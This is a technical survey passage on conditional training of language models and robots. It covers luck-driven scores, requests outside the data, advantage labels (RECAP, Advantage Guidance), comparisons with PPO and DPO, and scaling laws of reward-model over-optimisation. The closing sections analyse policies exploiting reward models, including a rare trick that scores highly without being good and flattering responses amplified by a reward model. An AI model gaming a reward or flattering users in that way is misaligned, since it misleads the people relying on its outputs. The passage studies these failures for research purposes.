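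## When asking for a high score does not give a good response

A self-distilled model needs no condition in its prompt. With the methods in the earlier sections, the developer still has to request a score, and the highest one isn't always the best choice. Some responses earn high scores by luck. The developer may also request a score that isn't in the data, or want a combination of good steps that never appeared together in one attempt. The model may also learn to ignore the condition.

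### Luck mistaken for quality

Suppose the reference model gives two answers to a prompt equally often. Answer S always scores 6. Raters disagree about answer R, which scores 9 one time in five and 2 otherwise, for an average of 3.4. The table shows what an exactly trained model does under different requests.

| Requested score | Share of S | Share of R | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 4.7 |
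| 9 | 0% | 100% | 3.4 |
| At least 6 | 83% | 17% | 5.6 |
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 6.0 |

Only R ever scores 9, so requesting a 9 gives R every time, which is worse than making no request. Requesting "at least 6" does better because S always meets that standard and R meets it only one time in five. The best request is 6, but the developer would have to learn this by trying several requests and measuring the average score of the responses to each.

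This is consistent with the earlier result that conditioning never lowers approval, because that result concerns the chance of getting the requested feedback. Requesting a 9 raises the chance of a 9 from 10% to 20%, but it lowers the average score because the other 80% of ratings are 2s.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe this failure in the Decision Transformer and similar methods, which condition on the total reward still to come. In their simplest task, an agent chooses among three actions, each of which makes up a third of the training data. One action always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. This gamble makes up a third of the attempts that earned exactly 1, so a perfectly trained model takes it a third of the time when asked for 1, and the model's average reward is $\tfrac23\times1+\tfrac13\times(-2.5)=-0.17$.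 More data would not help, because the gamble would still make up a third of the attempts that earned 1.

Paster and colleagues also prove when a request is reliable. Write $s_t$ for the agent's situation at step $t$, $a_t$ for its action, and $z$ for the requested outcome. If training is exact and the outcome occurs in the data, the agent always achieves it if and only if

$$P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1})=P(s_t\mid s_0,a_0,\dots,a_{t-1},z).$$

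In other words, the outcome must give no further information about how the environment responded to the agent's actions. The gamble breaks this condition because knowing that a gambler earned 1 tells us that the gambler won.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, give a guarantee that tolerates a little randomness. It rests on three assumptions:

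1. From every starting situation, at least a share $\alpha$ of the recorded attempts earned the requested total.
2. Each action leads to one fixed reward and next situation, except with a probability of at most $\epsilon$.
3. The agent subtracts each reward from the request as it arrives, as the Decision Transformer does.

For a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average total then falls short of the request by at most

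$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

If nothing is random, the shortfall is zero, and requesting the best achievable total gives the best policy. But the guarantee weakens quickly as $\epsilon$ grows. With 10 steps and a requested total that 10% of attempts reached, the bound on the shortfall is $1200\,\epsilon$. This is 0.12 when $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and 12 when $\epsilon$ is 0.01, which is more than the largest possible total.

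Brandfonbrener and colleagues also construct a task in which no request gives the best policy. For example, suppose a good action makes up 10% of the data and succeeds 90% of the time, while a bad action makes up 90% and succeeds 10% of the time. Each action then accounts for half of the successes, so requesting success produces each one half the time and succeeds in 50% of attempts. Always taking the good action would succeed in 90%. This failure is milder than the earlier one with answers S and R, where repeatedly requesting a 9 would never bring back S. Here, conditioning raises the success rate from 18% in the data to 50%, and a second exact round would raise it to 82%.

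### Single answers and longer tasks

When a language model writes a single answer, adding a token has only one possible result, so the rater is the only source of luck. An automatic checker that always gives the same response the same score removes that source, so the developer can safely ask the model for a response that passes. A faulty derivation that reaches the right number still passes, but this is a weakness in the checker's standard rather than luck, because the same text would pass again.

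The situation of answers S and R can arise with human raters and with language models that sample their verdicts. Averaging several ratings of each response helps. With two ratings, R averages at least 6 only when both are 9, which happens 4% of the time. Requesting "at least 6" then gives S in 96% of cases, and the average score is 5.9. Requesting a 9 still gives only R, because lucky scores are rarer after averaging but still occur.

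Tasks with several turns are riskier, because users and tools respond in ways that the model doesn't control. Paster and colleagues list conversation among the real tasks with this kind of randomness. Suppose a customer with two bookings asks an assistant to cancel "my booking". If the assistant asks which one, it always scores 8, because it loses 2 points for the extra question. If it guesses, it scores 10 when right and 0 when wrong, which averages 5 if each booking is equally likely. But only the lucky guesses scored 10 in training, so a model asked for a 10 always guesses. A perfectly consistent rater wouldn't prevent this, because the score of a guess depends on which booking the customer happened to mean.

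In these cases, the label should describe how well the agent's behaviour works on average. Paster and colleagues do this with ESPER. One network sorts the recorded attempts into groups, and a second predicts how the environment will respond to each action. The first network is trained to form groups that help predict the agent's actions but don't improve the second network's predictions. ESPER then labels every attempt with the average total reward of its group, and conditional training proceeds as usual. The table compares ESPER with ordinary conditioning and with CQL, which learns a value function. A score of 1 is the best average that any policy could achieve.

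| Task | Conditioning on the total reward | CQL | Conditioning on the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| The puzzle game 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The results come from three training runs per method, on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed or adapted to expose the problem. They are good evidence for the diagnosis, but don't show how often luck misleads models on ordinary data.

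### Advantage as the condition

Conditioning on the advantage is a more common way to average out luck. In the example with answers S and R, suppose a model predicts that S scores 6 on average and R scores 3.4. The average for the prompt is 4.7, so S has an advantage of 1.3 and R has an advantage of −1.3. If the developer labels each answer by the sign of its advantage and requests "positive", the trained model gives only S.

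Subtracting the prompt's average from a single observed score doesn't remove the effect of luck. An R that happened to score 9 would have an apparent advantage of $9-4.7=4.3$, higher than S's. One R in five would get the label "positive", and the result would be the same as requesting "at least 6". To remove the effect of luck, the developer needs to estimate each action's average score.

Amin and colleagues follow this approach in RECAP, the method they used to train the robot model $\pi^*_{0.6}$. It repeats three steps:

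1. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. An operator may take control to correct a mistake.
2. A value function learns from all the attempts so far to predict the final outcome from the current camera images and the instruction.
3. The robot model trains on all the recorded actions with a supervised loss. The text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" precedes each action.

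The reward is −1 for every step until the task ends, with a large additional penalty for failure. On a task that is going well, the value $V$ is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage compares the value before and after the next $N$ steps:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+N-1}r_k+V(o_{t+N})-V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. If 50 steps of work reduce the expected remaining time from 400 steps to 320, the advantage is $-50-320+400=30$, because the robot saved 30 steps. Chance events after those 50 steps affect the estimate only through $V$, which averages over them. Luck within the 50 steps still counts.

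An action gets the label "positive" if its advantage exceeds a threshold chosen for the task. The value function also trains with a cross-entropy loss, on totals divided into 201 bins, so the procedure needs no policy gradient.

Amin and colleagues label every human correction "positive" without consulting the value function. *ROVE* challenges this for humanoid robots, whose operators often hesitate or pull the hands back before they regain control. It penalises this adaptation phase so that the value function doesn't treat it as progress. It also trains the value function to give more weight to better-than-expected outcomes. This helps when the data mix skilled and clumsy attempts from similar situations. But in a task with a lot of chance, it would also give more weight to lucky outcomes and bring back part of the problem.

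### Requests outside the data

The conditional loss doesn't constrain the model's behaviour under a score that never occurs in training. Zhou and Levine (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance*, requested increasingly high advantages for a simulated robot's actions. Success dropped sharply on tasks whose data came from near-expert demonstrations. Among tasks with more varied data, it dropped sharply on the longest and less on the others. Zhou and Levine attribute the drops to requests outside the training range. Near-expert data cover a narrower range of advantages because most of the recorded actions are similarly good.

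A score may also be achievable but too rare to appear. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show this with a task in which chance does not affect the result of an action. On the better of two routes, each good move earns 1, but the recorded agent made such moves only 10% of the time. On the worse route, each good move earns 0.5, and the agent made it half the time. To earn a total of 1, the agent needed either one good move on the better route, with a probability of about 0.1, or two on the worse route, with a probability of about 0.25. Requesting a total of 1 therefore favours the worse route, and so does requesting any other whole-number total that the worse route can reach.

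In a task of about 20 steps, the worse route can earn at most about 10. Asking for a higher score would lead to the better route, but scoring that high takes more than ten good moves, each with a 10% chance, so fewer than one attempt in 10 billion would provide an example. A method that learns the value of individual moves needs examples of each move, but not of a whole attempt that contains them all.

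Even when examples exist, the guarantee improves slowly as more are added. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' error bound, the part that depends on the amount of data shrinks with the fourth root of that amount, so halving that part takes 16 times as many attempts. They find a similar rate for imitating the best attempts, a form of filtering.

Developers can avoid requesting scores outside the range of the data by using relative labels. The top quantile in Quark and the positive label in RECAP describe responses that exist in the data, whereas a score of 10 may not occur. Ranking within each prompt also helps, because some responses fit the label "best fifth for this prompt" even on a hard question where none scores above 6.

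### Good parts of different attempts

Suppose two software agents have tried to repair the same program many times. One always finds the fault quickly, which earns 2 points, but writes a poor fix, which earns nothing. The other finds the fault slowly, which earns nothing, but writes a good fix, which earns 5. The recorded totals are 2 and 5. An agent that found the fault quickly and fixed it well would earn 7.

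A conditional model asked for a score of 5 imitates the second agent. If it is asked for a 7, it has no example to imitate, because nothing in the data scored 7. Researchers call the ability to combine the two halves "trajectory stitching", and Brandfonbrener and colleagues give theoretical and experimental evidence that conditioning on the total reward doesn't provide it in general, even with unlimited data. Methods based on dynamic programming, which work out the value of a situation from the values of the situations that follow it, can combine the halves.

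Conditioning on the advantage can also combine them if the value function treats the situation after finding the fault as the same for both agents. If each agent supplied half of the data, the average total reward is 3.5 from the start and 2.5 from the point where the fault has been found. The table gives the advantage of each choice.

| Choice | Reward plus later value | Value before the choice | Advantage |
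|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fault quickly | 2 + 2.5 | 3.5 | +1.0 |
| Find the fault slowly | 0 + 2.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 |
| Write a good fix | 5 | 2.5 | +2.5 |
| Write a poor fix | 0 | 2.5 | −2.5 |

Requesting "positive" at both stages gives the quick search and the good fix. A robot that acts on its current camera images can easily treat two such situations as the same. A language model usually has the whole history in its input, and histories with a quick search always ended in a poor fix. Whether the model writes a good fix depends on how well it generalises from the other agent's histories.

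When the task is to write a single answer, two responses never reach the same situation after their words differ, because the situation includes every earlier word. A model may still combine a good opening from one response with a good ending from another, but only by generalising, because the distribution of the training data doesn't guarantee that it will.

### When the model ignores the condition

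A model may also learn from the responses and pay no attention to the scores. The next-token loss gives it little reason to do otherwise. Perfect use of the condition reduces the average loss on a response by the mutual information $I(y;c\mid x)$, which measures how much the response and the condition reveal about each other. This can't exceed the condition's entropy $H(c\mid x)$, a measure of how unpredictable the condition is:

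$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y\mid x,c)\big]=I(y;c\mid x)\le H(c\mid x)\le\log K,$$

where $K$ is the number of different labels. With two labels, the whole response can gain at most $\log 2=0.69$. If the loss averages 0.5 per token, a 500-token response has a total loss of 250, and ignoring the label increases it by less than 0.3%.

Zhou and Levine found an extreme case in which requesting an advantage further above the average had effectively no impact on performance. They trained policies on the advantage as a number, as Kumar and colleagues had proposed in 2019, and tested them on 20 simulated tasks from OGBench, a benchmark in which robot arms move cubes, operate objects in a scene or solve a button puzzle.

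Two more tests support the explanation that the policies ignored the number. When Zhou and Levine replaced the true advantages with random ones, the training gradient barely changed direction. Raising the requested advantage from the 10th to the 90th percentile changed the robot's actions less than half as much as changing the random noise from which the policy generates them. A transformer with more than twice as many weights responded more to the request but performed no better.

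Part of the cause is that recorded data usually contain only one action for a given situation, so they don't show how a better action would have differed from a worse one. Developers of language models can sample several responses to the same prompt, which lets them show this difference. This may help explain why language models such as Luo and colleagues' responded strongly to the condition.

Zhou and Levine fill the gap with what they call action imagination. For each recorded action, they sample seven more from the unconditional policy in the same situation and use a value function to estimate the advantages of all eight. They then rescale the advantages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 within that situation. This worked much better than rescaling over a whole batch or dataset, which is consistent with the argument for ranking responses within a prompt.

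They also change what the conditional part of the network has to learn. Their policies use flow matching, which turns random noise into an action through a series of small steps, and the network predicts the velocity of each step. Zhou and Levine write this velocity as

$$v(x_t,t,s,c)=v_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t,s)+v_\theta(x_t,t,s,c),$$

where $x_t$ is the partly formed action at time $t$, $s$ is the situation and $c$ is the requested advantage. The reference network $v_{\mathrm{ref}}$ learns ordinary imitation without the condition. The residual network $v_\theta$ learns only the correction, so it can't reduce the loss much further by learning ordinary imitation again. Both changes made the policy more responsive and improved its performance, and the combination made it more responsive than either change alone.

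### Matching a score and maximising it

A policy that follows its numerical condition exactly aims for the requested value. If the requested advantage is 1, an action with an advantage of 3 is as wrong as one with −1. Reinforcement learning always pushes the policy towards the action with the higher advantage.

Increasing the guidance weight $w$, which strengthens the condition at sampling time, makes the match closer. Suppose the training label is the advantage $A(s,a)$ plus bell-curve noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Zhou and Levine show that guidance towards a request $c$ then gives

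$$\pi_w(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{w\,(c-A(s,a))^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The squared distance penalises actions that score above the requested score as much as those that score equally far below it. Two-label guidance avoids this because a better action is always at least as likely as a worse one to have the label "positive".

Zhou and Levine's solution, contrastive guidance, uses two requests, a high one $c_+$ and a low one $c_-$. It multiplies the reference policy by the ratio of the two conditional policies, raised to the power $w$. Taking the logarithm of that ratio shows why this works. By Bayes' rule it is, up to a constant,

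$$\frac{-(c_+-A)^2+(c_--A)^2}{2\sigma^2}=\frac{(c_+-c_-)\,A}{\sigma^2}+\text{constant}.$$

The terms in $A^2$ cancel, so the logarithm increases linearly with the advantage. The resulting policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{A/\beta}$, with $1/\beta=w(c_+-c_-)/\sigma^2$. This is the optimal policy for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

For a numerical example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three actions with advantages of −1, 1 and 3, and let $\sigma=1$.

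| Sampling method | Advantage −1 | Advantage 1 | Advantage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1, weight 1 | 10.6% | 78.7% | 10.6% |
| Request 1, weight 3 | 0.2% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Contrast 1 with −1, weight 1 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Contrastive guidance finds the best action without requesting a score as high as 3. Zhou and Levine always request scores of 1 and −1, which are one standard deviation above and below the average, so both are well within the data. The derivation is exact for finished actions but approximate for the steps that form them. Very large guidance weights still made performance worse.

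The table gives their success rates in percent, averaged over the tasks in each group. The last three groups come from OCBench, whose data are mostly near-expert demonstrations. The two-label method comes from Frans and colleagues, and EDP trains a policy directly on the gradient of a learned value function. All four methods used the same value estimates.

| Tasks | Advantage as a number | Two labels with guidance | EDP | Advantage Guidance |
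|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cube (5) | 91.8 | 84.9 | 99.0 | 94.9 |
| Two cubes (5) | 2.5 | 1.2 | 5.8 | 7.9 |
| Scene (5) | 91.5 | 92.9 | 73.8 | 86.0 |
| Puzzle (5) | 2.9 | 1.5 | 63.8 | 79.3 |
| One block (1) | 73.5 | 77.9 | 79.5 | 95.9 |
| Two blocks (2) | 61.8 | 76.5 | 84.0 | 91.4 |
| Chamber (3) | 46.3 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 73.3 |

On the first 20 tasks, Advantage Guidance gets almost all of its lead over plain advantage conditioning from the puzzle. On the other 15, it averages 62.9%, compared with 61.9% for plain advantage conditioning. The six demonstration tasks give broader support, since Advantage Guidance did best on all of them.

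Zhou and Levine also compared ways of sampling from the policy trained with imagined actions and the residual network. On the first 20 tasks, a single well-chosen request did about as well as contrastive guidance. On the demonstration tasks, where high requests fall outside the data, contrastive guidance did much better. They tested only robot control. A developer could subtract a language model's predictions under two scores in the same way, but would then face the error of token-by-token guidance.

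### Advantage labels on physical and simulated robots

RECAP is the largest reported success for advantage labels. Amin and colleagues trained robots to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso, and measured throughput as successful completions per hour. Adding the robots' own experience more than doubled throughput on espresso and on the laundry task with varied clothing, and roughly halved the failure rate. Another test used one kind of shirt, in a starting position that often made the earlier policy fold the collar the wrong way. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97% without any human corrections.

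The doubling is relative to a model fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, so it reflects both the extra data and the labels. Amin and colleagues compared ways of learning from the same data on the simpler laundry task, where weighted regression and a version of PPO had much lower throughput than RECAP. They didn't test filtering, the closest alternative. *ROVE* did, and labels worked better, as described earlier. Over three rounds of ROVE's method, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

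Kripner and Straka (2026) found no benefit in a more precise test, reported in *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*. They fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence, to move a chess king between named squares with a small robot arm. They ran the comparison in simulation, with 1,000 demonstrations and 1,000 of the model's own attempts, and tested each policy on 1,000 moves. The baseline imitated the demonstrations alone. Three other policies were trained with labels. The first got its labels from a value function, as in RECAP. The second got them from two value functions, each labelling only attempts it hadn't trained on. The third used labels for whole attempts, based on whether they succeeded.

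| Training | Success after 79,000 updates | Success after 165,000 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 30% | 32% |
| Demonstrations and successful attempts (filtering) | 33% | 34% |
| All data with advantage or outcome labels | 30–31% | 29–32% |

Each figure is uncertain by about three points either way, so filtering's small lead may be due to chance. But an improvement as large as the one Amin and colleagues reported would have been obvious.

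The label affected how often the policy succeeded. With outcome labels, the policy succeeded in 30% of trials when asked for "positive", 26% with no label and 24% when asked for "negative". Learning to tell good behaviour from bad therefore isn't enough to beat imitation of the demonstrations. A guidance weight of 1.5 gave a success rate of 31%, and a weight of 2.5 lowered it to 23%.

The value function separated the two kinds of attempt only weakly, labelling 72% of the moments in successful attempts positive and 48% of those in failed ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the outcome labels didn't need the value function and did no better. Kripner and Straka also left out two parts of the original method, RECAP: the use of advantage labels throughout pretraining on tens of thousands of hours of robot data, and people correcting the robot's mistakes. When an automatic controller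 supplied corrections in the chess task, the labelled policy beat the baseline on the harder set of moves, 35% to 30%, but did worse on the easier set, 46% to 50%. Each result comes from a single training run on one task.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports another weak result for a version of RECAP, which it tested on physical robots in five tasks, including flower arranging and packing a phone into its box. The starting policies succeeded in 81.0% of trials on average, and one round of RECAP raised this to about 86%. The paper's own system, which imitates successful attempts, reached 97.3%. On phone packing, RECAP lowered the success rate from 79.2% to 75.0%, while the paper's system reached 98.3%.

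This result does not clearly show that filtering is better, because the successful system kept collecting data as it learned, with up to 96 robots, while its developers ran RECAP for only one round. The system also used failed attempts to find the parts of successful attempts most worth practising, though the policy never trained on the failed attempts' actions. With 16 robots, that selection gave 86.7% on phone packing, while sampling evenly from the successes gave 64.2%, well below the starting policy.

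## Comparison with reward-model methods

Conditional training often relies on a reward model but doesn't optimise against it. Quark took its toxicity scores from a classifier, and Yang and colleagues wrote the scores of several reward models into the prompt. Conditional training uses such scores to label existing responses, and doesn't search for new responses that would score higher.

| Method | Responses used in training | What the score does |
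|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Existing ones | Selects responses |
| Weighted regression | Existing ones | Multiplies the loss |
| Conditional training | Existing ones | Appears in the input |
| Direct preference optimisation | Existing pairs | Shows which response is better |
| PPO or GRPO | New samples throughout training | Multiplies the gradient |

Developers can also repeat the methods that use existing responses, sampling new responses for each round. Conditional training can learn directly from human ratings and needs only one per response, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons between responses.

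### Four uses of one reward model

In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) compared conditional training, filtering, weighted regression and PPO on an 8-billion-parameter model at NVIDIA. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 instructions with responses, then trained a reward model of the same size on two public datasets of human preferences. For the comparison, they drew about 100,000 examples from the instruction and preference data, scored every response, and rescaled the scores to mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

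Conditional training placed the score, to one decimal place, just before each response, and the model was prompted with a score of 5.0 at use. Filtering kept responses that scored above 0. Weighted regression used $\beta=5$. PPO generated its own responses to the same prompts. GPT-4 then rated each model's answers to 160 prompts for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Training | Vicuna prompts | MT-bench prompts | Average | A100 GPU hours |
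|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned starting model) | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Filtering | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Weighted regression | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Conditional training | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| PPO | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

Conditional training and PPO performed about equally well. The researchers also ranked the answers by hand and again found the two about equal, ahead of filtering, the starting model and weighted regression, in that order. They judged richness, clarity and friendliness but didn't check whether the answers were true. The published GPT-4 prompt shows all five answers together, with the conditional model's first, which may have helped that model slightly.

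Conditional training used 9% of PPO's GPU hours. Weighted regression used equally few, so the saving comes from training on existing responses, not from putting the score in the input. A developer who repeats conditional training with new samples needs more compute to generate them. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't fully optimised their PPO system, which spread four models over many machines and left some idle while others ran.

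The baselines differ in quality. With $\beta=5$, weighted regression counts a response that scores 2.5 only 2.7 times as much as one that scores −2.5. If the scores follow a bell curve, this weighting raises the average score of the training data by 0.2 standard deviations, whereas filtering at 0 raises it by 0.8. Weighted regression was therefore close to plain fine-tuning on everything, including responses that people had rejected, so its poor result is weak evidence about the method. For PPO, the paper lists one sensible set of settings, with a KL coefficient of 0.01, and reports no search for better ones.

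The requested score is surprising because most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5. If scores followed a bell curve, fewer than one response in three million would score above 5. Zhou and Levine's robots did badly when asked for scores outside their data, but this language model did well, perhaps because it had learned how higher-scoring responses generally differ from lower-scoring ones. Requesting lower scores produced worse answers, as it should. When asked for time-management advice with a score of 0, the model replied with a short question, and with a score of −5 it produced a garbled request for Python code. The model trained with PPO has no such control over answer quality.

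### Mathematics problems with step labels

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, had no conditional method of their own to promote. They trained Llama 2 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems with PPO, repeated filtering and a form of conditional training that labels each step of a solution. To label a step, they completed the solution several times from that point and marked the step "good" if at least half of the completions were correct. Using several completions reduces the effect of luck on the label, as recommended in the previous section.

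The table gives percentages. "Solved in 96" means that at least one of 96 samples was right.

| Training | Accuracy, 7B | Accuracy, 13B | Solved in 96, 7B | Solved in 96, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 41 | 48 | 72 | 84 |
| Repeated filtering | 48 | 53 | 80 | 88 |
| Conditional training on step labels | 45 | 51 | 73 | 83 |
| PPO, right-or-wrong reward | 44 | 51 | 77 | 85 |
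| PPO with a learned reward model | 46 | 51 | 79 | 83 |

Conditional training performed as well as PPO but worse than filtering, even though it used training solutions that the best filtered model had found. When Havrilla and colleagues sampled without requesting a label, the model often wrote "bad" before a valid step and went on to the right answer. They conclude that the model hadn't learned to tell good steps from bad ones.

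Havrilla and colleagues tuned PPO more than conditional training, the reverse of most comparisons in this field. For PPO, they tested several value network designs, sampling temperatures and numbers of samples, and found that a KL penalty was essential to keep the model from collapsing after about a hundred updates. For conditional training, their main result used equal numbers of good and bad labels, the ratio that performed worst in their follow-up test. A better ratio might have narrowed the gap with filtering.

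Other direct comparisons come from researchers who were proposing a conditional method. In these, Quark did at least as well as PPO, Chain of Hindsight at least as well as RLHF, and the feedback-conditional policy at least as well as GRPO. Together with Havrilla and colleagues' result, these comparisons make it plausible that conditional methods roughly match PPO on the models of 2022 to 2024, but not that they are better in general.

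### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is not the only rival. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, also trains on existing responses and also needs no gradient from the rater. It starts from the optimal policy for a KL-penalised reward, $\pi^*\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$. Solving this for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

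The term with $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Putting that difference into the reward model's loss turns it into a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

The developer needs pairs of responses to the same prompt, while conditional training can use single ratings. However, the finished model needs no condition, and $\beta$ gives some control over how far it moves from the starting model.

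In direct preference optimisation, $\beta$ controls how far the model moves from the reference model less tightly than it appears to. If each pair has one fixed label, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses' log-ratios grows, whatever the value of $\beta$. Because the loss depends only on this gap, it also falls if the preferred response becomes half as likely while the rejected one becomes a hundredth as likely, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody rated. The conditional loss, by contrast, has a finite target for every label, which is the frequency with which each response occurs under that label.

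Preference pairs also discard how good each response is. Suppose two responses score 9 and 8. DPO lowers the probability of the second, although it is nearly as good as the first. Reward-augmented preference data avoid this by combining DPO with conditioning. The developer uses each pair twice, with a different requested score in the prompt each time. The response that scored 9 is preferred when the prompt requests a 9, and the other is preferred when it requests an 8. The model learns that each response suits a different request, and the developer requests a high score when using the model. Unlike plain conditional training, this method compares responses with each other, but the developer again faces the problem of choosing which score to request.

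Neither Hu and colleagues nor Havrilla and colleagues included DPO in their comparisons, so their results show how conditional training compares with PPO but not whether it is the best way to learn from a fixed dataset. DPO should achieve most of the same reduction in GPU hours, since it doesn't generate responses during training either.

### The measured laws of over-optimisation

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check" (quoted in Willison, 2024) and said that RLHF can't run for long before the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

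In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how this happens. Human judgements are too expensive for such a study, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preferences between pairs of responses. They then optimised against one of these imperfect copies and checked whether the responses improved according to the gold model. They tested PPO and best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score.

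Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to each reward model. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-$n$, the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the gain peaks at 1.25 when the divergence is 6.25, and falls to zero when the divergence reaches 25. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, then confirmed its prediction up to $n=60{,}000$.

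Larger reward models and more comparisons postponed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model did little better than guessing. PPO needed much more divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same effect, so Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare methods. In their tests, a KL penalty achieved no more than stopping earlier, although they suspect this result depends on the settings.

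Over-optimisation still occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the over-optimisation curve from reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. Smaller models, and models held closer to the reference model, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not stop the over-optimisation.

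Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of feedback to the law. Suppose that the true quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. From $M$ comparisons and a divergence of at most $K$, no policy can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with $K$ follows from an inequality that holds for every $t>0$, namely that the gain is at most $K/t+t\sigma^2/2$. The best choice, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The part with $M$ reflects the fact that comparisons reveal nothing about responses that appear in none of them. The policy can at best pick the finest of the responses compared, and the maximum of many bell-curve draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

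The bound applies regardless of how the policy learns from the comparisons, so it covers conditional training too. A model that reproduces the top fifth of responses has a divergence of 1.61, so it can gain at most $1.79\,\sigma$. With perfect scores it gains $1.40\,\sigma$, which is most of that maximum.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They measured the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ could reach. For the smallest reward model, the predicted $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in that score, against 57.1% for $M$ itself. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact form. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. The researchers selected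 and reweighted samples from a fixed model rather than training a policy, so the experiment is closer to conditional training than to PPO.

### What a bounded step prevents

One exact round of conditioning can make a response at most $1/m$ times as likely as before, where $m$ is the share of responses with the requested label. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trick that always earns a top score without being any good. Requesting the top fifth can raise the trick's frequency to at most 5 in 10,000, whereas a model trained with PPO could eventually use it in nearly every response. If conditioning follows Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ curve, the same limit keeps the model on the rising part of that curve. With the constants above, one step to the top fifth would then give about three-quarters of the peak gain.

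The limit doesn't help with errors that are already common. If one response in ten flatters the user, and the reward model puts all of these in the top fifth, half of the conditional model's responses will flatter the user.

Ordinary noise in the scores also remains. When a score is true quality $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, and both follow bell curves, Gao and colleagues show that a score one point above average indicates a response whose quality is above average by

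$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

points. If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent improvement is real, under conditioning as under any other method. Noise of this kind never makes quality fall as the score rises, so the decline past the peak must come from errors of another sort, such as rare responses that the reward model badly overrates. Those are the errors that a bounded step keeps in check.

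Repeating the process removes this protection. After five rounds, each requesting the top fifth of fresh samples, the trick could be $5^5=3{,}125$ times as common as at the start and appear in 31% of responses. The limit also does not apply when the guidance weight is above 1 or when the requested score never occurs in the data, like the 5.0 that Hu and colleagues requested.

Havrilla and colleagues point to earlier studies in which PPO beat repeated filtering at satisfying human preferences. They suggest that PPO's KL penalty and its limit on each update protect it from a faulty reward model, while repeated filtering lacks this protection. Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty makes that explanation doubtful, but supervised training can still lead to over-optimisation, and the number of training rounds matters more than the loss used in each.

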